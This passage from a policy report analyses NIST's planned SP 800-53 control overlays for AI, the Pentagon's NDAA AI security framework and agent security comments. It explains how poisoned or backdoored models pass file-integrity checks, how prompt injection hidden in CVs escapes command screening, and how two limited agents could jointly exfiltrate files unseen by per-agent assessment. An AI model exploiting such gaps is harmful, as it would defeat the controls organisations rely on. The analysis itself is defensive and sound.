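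NIST, however, preferred a separate section for the AI supply chain. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session also proposes minimum content for an AI bill of materials, which is a list of what went into a system. The list might have 14 core elements, including the sources of the training data, the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and evidence of which weights are actually running. NIST wants it to supplement the bills of materials that already exist for software, but admits that the work might distract from the Profile's main purpose. This proposal involves more new writing about AI than any of the other spring proposals, though organisations would still be free to ignore it.

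These preferences remain proposals. When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. In late November 2026, the NCCoE still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's roadmap includes a third workshop, the initial public draft, and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

### The Pentagon's AI security framework

Congress has meanwhile given the Pentagon instructions that would bind its contractors. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, two days after NIST released its draft. Section 1513, which covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, requires the defence secretary to develop a framework for applying "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" to certain AI technologies (quoted in Nextgov, *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber,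 intelligence matters*, 2025). The Pentagon must tailor the requirements by weighing costs against benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) and then write the framework into its procurement rules (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

Section 1512 requires a separate security policy for all AI used within the department, covering risks such as data poisoning and jailbreaks. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes this policy as "an extension or augmentation to existing cybersecurity frameworks", which shows that Congress required it to build on them. The report's shorter description of the procurement framework in section 1513 doesn't mention this requirement, so it is unclear from the report whether that framework must build on existing ones too. The word "augmentation"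 also leaves room for the policy to include new controls, like those in NIST's 2015 supply-chain overlay.

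## How control overlays tailor SP 800-53 to AI, and how agents test them

NIST maintains that SP 800-53 is flexible enough for AI, and whether it is should become clearer once overlays are written from it. NIST proposed writing them in a concept paper on August 14, 2025, and opened a Slack channel where anyone could help (NIST, 2025). Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, described the plan as both new guidelines and an adaptation of existing standards, which is consistent because an overlay can be both.

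### The five use cases

NIST plans overlays for five ways of using or building AI, which NIST describes on its project site:

- Generative AI. Employees use a language model for internal work, such as summarising documents. The model runs on the organisation's own computers or a vendor's, and it looks up material in company files, on the web or in both before it answers.
- Predictive AI, such as a model that screens CVs, assesses loan applications or recommends products.
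- A single AI agent that makes decisions and acts with little human supervision.
- Several agents that work together.
- AI development. Here NIST wants to link SP 800-53 to its guides for developers on secure software practices and on preventing misuse of powerful models.

Separating these uses makes sense because attackers can attack them in different ways. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page that a language model looks up, but not in the numbers that a loan model reads.

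The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them, but they may have more effect than this implies. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect insurers and federal buyers to adopt it too.

### From attacks to controls

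*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) presents a four-step method. NIST chooses a use case, assesses the cybersecurity risks specific to it, selects and tailors controls for those risks, and looks for gaps.

NIST (2026) explained the selection in more detail in an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, issued for its January workshop. The drafters match the attacks and mitigations in NIST's taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. They then mark the controls an organisation should already have as part of the moderate baseline, and tailor the controls the use case needs. Each entry ends with the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so a reader worried about evasion (NISTAML.022) can find the relevant controls.

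Assuming that the baseline controls are already in place keeps the overlay short but means it is incomplete on its own. A retailer that has never used SP 800-53 could adopt every control in the overlay and still lack ordinary safeguards. NIST seems to know that this assumption is debatable, since it has asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit it.

### The model-poisoning example

Pillitteri and Vassilev worked through one "notional" example for an organisation that uses generative AI. They listed 13 risks, including prompt injection and leaks from users' conversations, and picked one, model poisoning.

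They then named 11 candidate controls and left the list open to additions. Suppose a company runs a language model on its own server. AC-06, Least Privilege, limits who can replace the model file. (NIST now adds a leading zero to single-digit control numbers.) CM-03 governs changes to the system, SC-28 protects the file in storage, and SI-07(01) checks whether anyone has altered it. SR-03 covers the supplier, and SI-10 covers the information entering the system. The other five cover the approved configuration, system partitioning, malicious code, monitoring, and software integrity in general.

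For the gap analysis, the company compares this list with its existing controls and checks which components each control covers. It might find that its integrity checks cover the operating system but not the model file, and extend them.

These controls would work well against an intruder who swaps the file, but much less well if the supplier had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages. The integrity check would pass because the company would receive exactly the file the supplier meant to send. Under SR-03 the company could ask how the supplier chose its training data, but it couldn't tell from the answer whether the model has a backdoor.

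Whether the gap analysis would catch this depends on what counts as a gap. In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev defined the last step as finding gaps between an organisation's existing controls and the controls for AI. A company that had applied all 11 would have no gap by that definition, although the worked example also includes checking where existing controls fail to address AI-specific risks. By May 2026, the last step in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) was to compare existing controls with the identified risks. The company could then apply every control on the list and still record that it has no way to check the model for a backdoor. The later wording is better because it lets a company find gaps in the catalogue as well as in its own use of it.

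### Eleven controls in the January 2026 outline

The outline for predictive AI is the best evidence so far on how far the catalogue stretches. NIST drafted entries for 11 controls and enhancements:

| Control or enhancement | In the moderate baseline? | What the new discussion adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Limits apply to services, pipelines and agents as well as people |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Include models, data pipelines and machine-learning software |
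| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | Small configuration changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Cover model files and machine-learning libraries |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Track weaknesses in the model, its data and its tools |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Set benchmarks for resilience to known attacks |
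| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring | No | Watch for corrupting data and runaway retraining |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Test whether attackers can extract training data |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Screen inputs for system commands |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Look for signs of poisoning, evasion and extraction |

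None of the 11 controls is new. Five belong to the moderate baseline and the other six do not. NIST leaves the requirements unchanged but writes new discussion text for all 11 and suggests a parameter value for RA-05. Four of the entries therefore only explain controls that the organisation should already have. The other seven count as tailoring, RA-05 because of the suggested parameter value and the remaining six because the overlay adds them to the baseline.

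NIST's explanation of AC-06 suggests measures that a security team could already take under the existing requirement but might not have thought of. AC-06 covers least privilege, which means giving each user only the access that a task requires. NIST adds that this applies to "non-human identities", including services and AI agents. It suggests separate identities for the pipeline that trains a model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it, each with access only to particular data, model files and computers. One of NIST's two use cases is a model that predicts which job candidates will succeed and learns from later hires. Under AC-06, the training pipeline could read the hiring records but not the payroll, and the service that scores CVs could use the model but not overwrite it.

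RA-05 is less convincing. It requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. For predictive AI, NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. Scanning after changes is useful because a retrained model may behave differently even when the software around it is the same, but the organisation still has to choose the interval. NIST also advises including model files in the scan without explaining what a scanner should look for in them. A backdoor in a model has no equivalent of the version number that lets a scanner recognise an outdated library. NIST nevertheless links the entry to two attacks on integrity, NISTAML.024 and NISTAML.026.

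### Where the existing requirements fall short

NIST ties four of the entries to evasion: CM-04, SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and SA-15(08). All four are about analysing or testing the system, not making it immune. SA-15(01) is the most demanding. Under its new discussion, organisations are not expected to deploy a model that misses their quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks. NIST put this sentence in the discussion, although it reads like a requirement. If NIST wants assessors to fail an organisation for deploying a model that is easy to fool, it will probably have to put the sentence in the control itself.

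SC-07(10) covers membership inference and other privacy attacks. It is one of the controls for protecting a system's boundary, which an organisation might monitor for someone copying files out. But membership inference needs only permitted queries, so there may be no suspicious transfer to block. NIST writes that "additional protections are needed" but doesn't name any in that entry.

The outline includes a relevant control elsewhere, in a list of 48 more candidates already in the catalogue. This control, SI-19(06), Differential Privacy, is a mathematical method of adding random noise so that a result hardly changes whether or not it includes any one person's record. Applied to training, it directly limits what an attacker can learn through membership inference. This supports NIST's side of the argument, because the catalogue already had a relevant safeguard that a security team might easily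 have overlooked. The drafters would still have to explain how much noise to use, since more noise protects patients better but usually makes the model less accurate.

The candidates also include controls for component provenance, penetration testing and output filtering. NIST could therefore produce a long overlay without writing any new controls. But that overlay might not be good enough, because the drafters begin by matching attacks to controls in the catalogue, and a control can match an attack without doing much to stop it.

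The tally also comes from an unfinished outline, in which NIST calls the 11 entries illustrative and the list of controls incomplete. Some of the matches between controls and attacks look provisional too. For example, SC-05(03) is an enhancement on denial of service, but NIST ties it to NISTAML.031, whose prefix denotes privacy attacks. NIST also asks reviewers about gaps, including any "opportunity to add new controls/control enhancements" that SP 800-53 lacks. The outline therefore supports the claim that existing controls cover much of what predictive AI needs, but NIST has not concluded that they are sufficient.

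### Input screening and language models

The entry for SI-03(08) shows why results for predictive AI may not transfer to other kinds of AI. NIST advises organisations to check incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This makes sense for NIST's other use case, a model that predicts machine failures from sensor readings, because the input should be numeric and a command would stand out. The model wouldn't execute the command, but another program might.

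A language model, however, can follow instructions written in ordinary prose, so screening for system commands would miss a sentence asking it to recommend a candidate. NIST also notes in the same entry that even a command that can't run shows that somebody is probing the system. The same is true of a failed prompt injection, so screening can alert an organisation to attacks on a language model, but the organisation shouldn't rely on it to block them.

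NIST wrote this entry only for predictive AI, so it would be unfair to read it as advice on chatbots. But the line between the two overlays is not entirely clear, because NIST classes CV screening as predictive AI and an employer could just as well use a language model for it. An employer that did so, but chose its overlay by the task, would get the wrong advice about hidden instructions in CVs. NIST says that organisations can combine overlays, and it could avoid the problem by telling readers to choose according to the model they use.

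### Agents

The agent overlay will be a harder test, because agents act on other systems as well as produce answers. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 500 responses, which NIST plans to use for the overlay.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement that agents pose novel threats and that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam count about 80 substantive comments, in which the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing documents. This supports overlays, though CAISI had pointed respondents to those documents and asked whether they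 needed extensions for agents. Some respondents also have a commercial interest in the answer. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for a standard.

Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, want at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. For example, a customer-service agent could propose any refund, but ordinary software would block any refund over $200 without a person's approval. Such a rule suits SP 800-53 well because an assessor can test it, and the result doesn't depend on whether somebody has manipulated the model.

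Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. The service that scores CVs does the same job every day, so an administrator can work out what access it needs. An agent told to resolve a complaint might need the customer's emails, then the billing system, then the warehouse records, in an order nobody planned. If the administrator grants all of this in advance, the agent has far more access than most complaints require, but otherwise it will keep stopping to ask for permission. Temporary permissions could help, and NIST might be able to provide for them through new discussion and parameters.

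Groups of agents are also harder to assess. Suppose one agent can read customer files and another can send email, but neither can do both. Each has only the access it needs, but the first can pass a file to the second, which sends it out. An assessor who checks the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. NIST listed multi-agent systems as a separate use case in 2025 and now plans to cover them in the same volume as single agents. That volume will have to explain how to assess agents as a group.

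NIST's method starts from a taxonomy of attacks, which has no obvious place for harm that an agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting a customer database by mistake. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance issued in October, defines incidents in which the AI system is the source of harm rather than the target, but still indexes its practices to the Cybersecurity Framework. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise distinguished attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It listed as future work an update of SP 800-61, the incident-response guide that Anthropic and Microsoft had criticised.

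The catalogue also covers risks other than attacks. For example, the candidate list for predictive AI includes automatic voltage controls, which protect equipment from faults in the power supply. AC-06 would limit what an agent can delete, whether an attacker or a misunderstanding led it to try. NIST could therefore add unintended actions to the risks it starts from and match controls to them in the same way.

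That approach may not be enough for detection. To monitoring software, an agent that deletes the wrong database with valid permissions might look much like one that deletes the right database. To tell them apart, the organisation would have to compare the agent's actions with what its user asked for. NIST could try to explain this comparison under SI-04, the control on system monitoring, but it may need a new enhancement if it wants assessors to check for it specifically.

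### The timetable

NIST's January outline describes an overview, numbered IR 8605, and four volumes of overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and, last, agents. In September 2025, NIST had presented generative AI as its first use case.

NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it promised drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. It planned to release the other volumes through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". On May 5 it was still working on those two drafts, and its slides scheduled the planned work for 2026 to early 2027.

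In early December 2026, NIST's project page still listed no public draft. The newest overlay document was the January outline, and the only later announcement was the project's name change in October. The first two volumes were therefore more than five months late.

The delay might improve the agent overlay, because the drafters could match controls directly to the index of agent attacks in the draft taxonomy that NIST released in November. But the project page still names the taxonomy's 2025 edition as a source for the overlays. To finish in 2027, NIST would have to publish, consult on and revise all five volumes in about a year.
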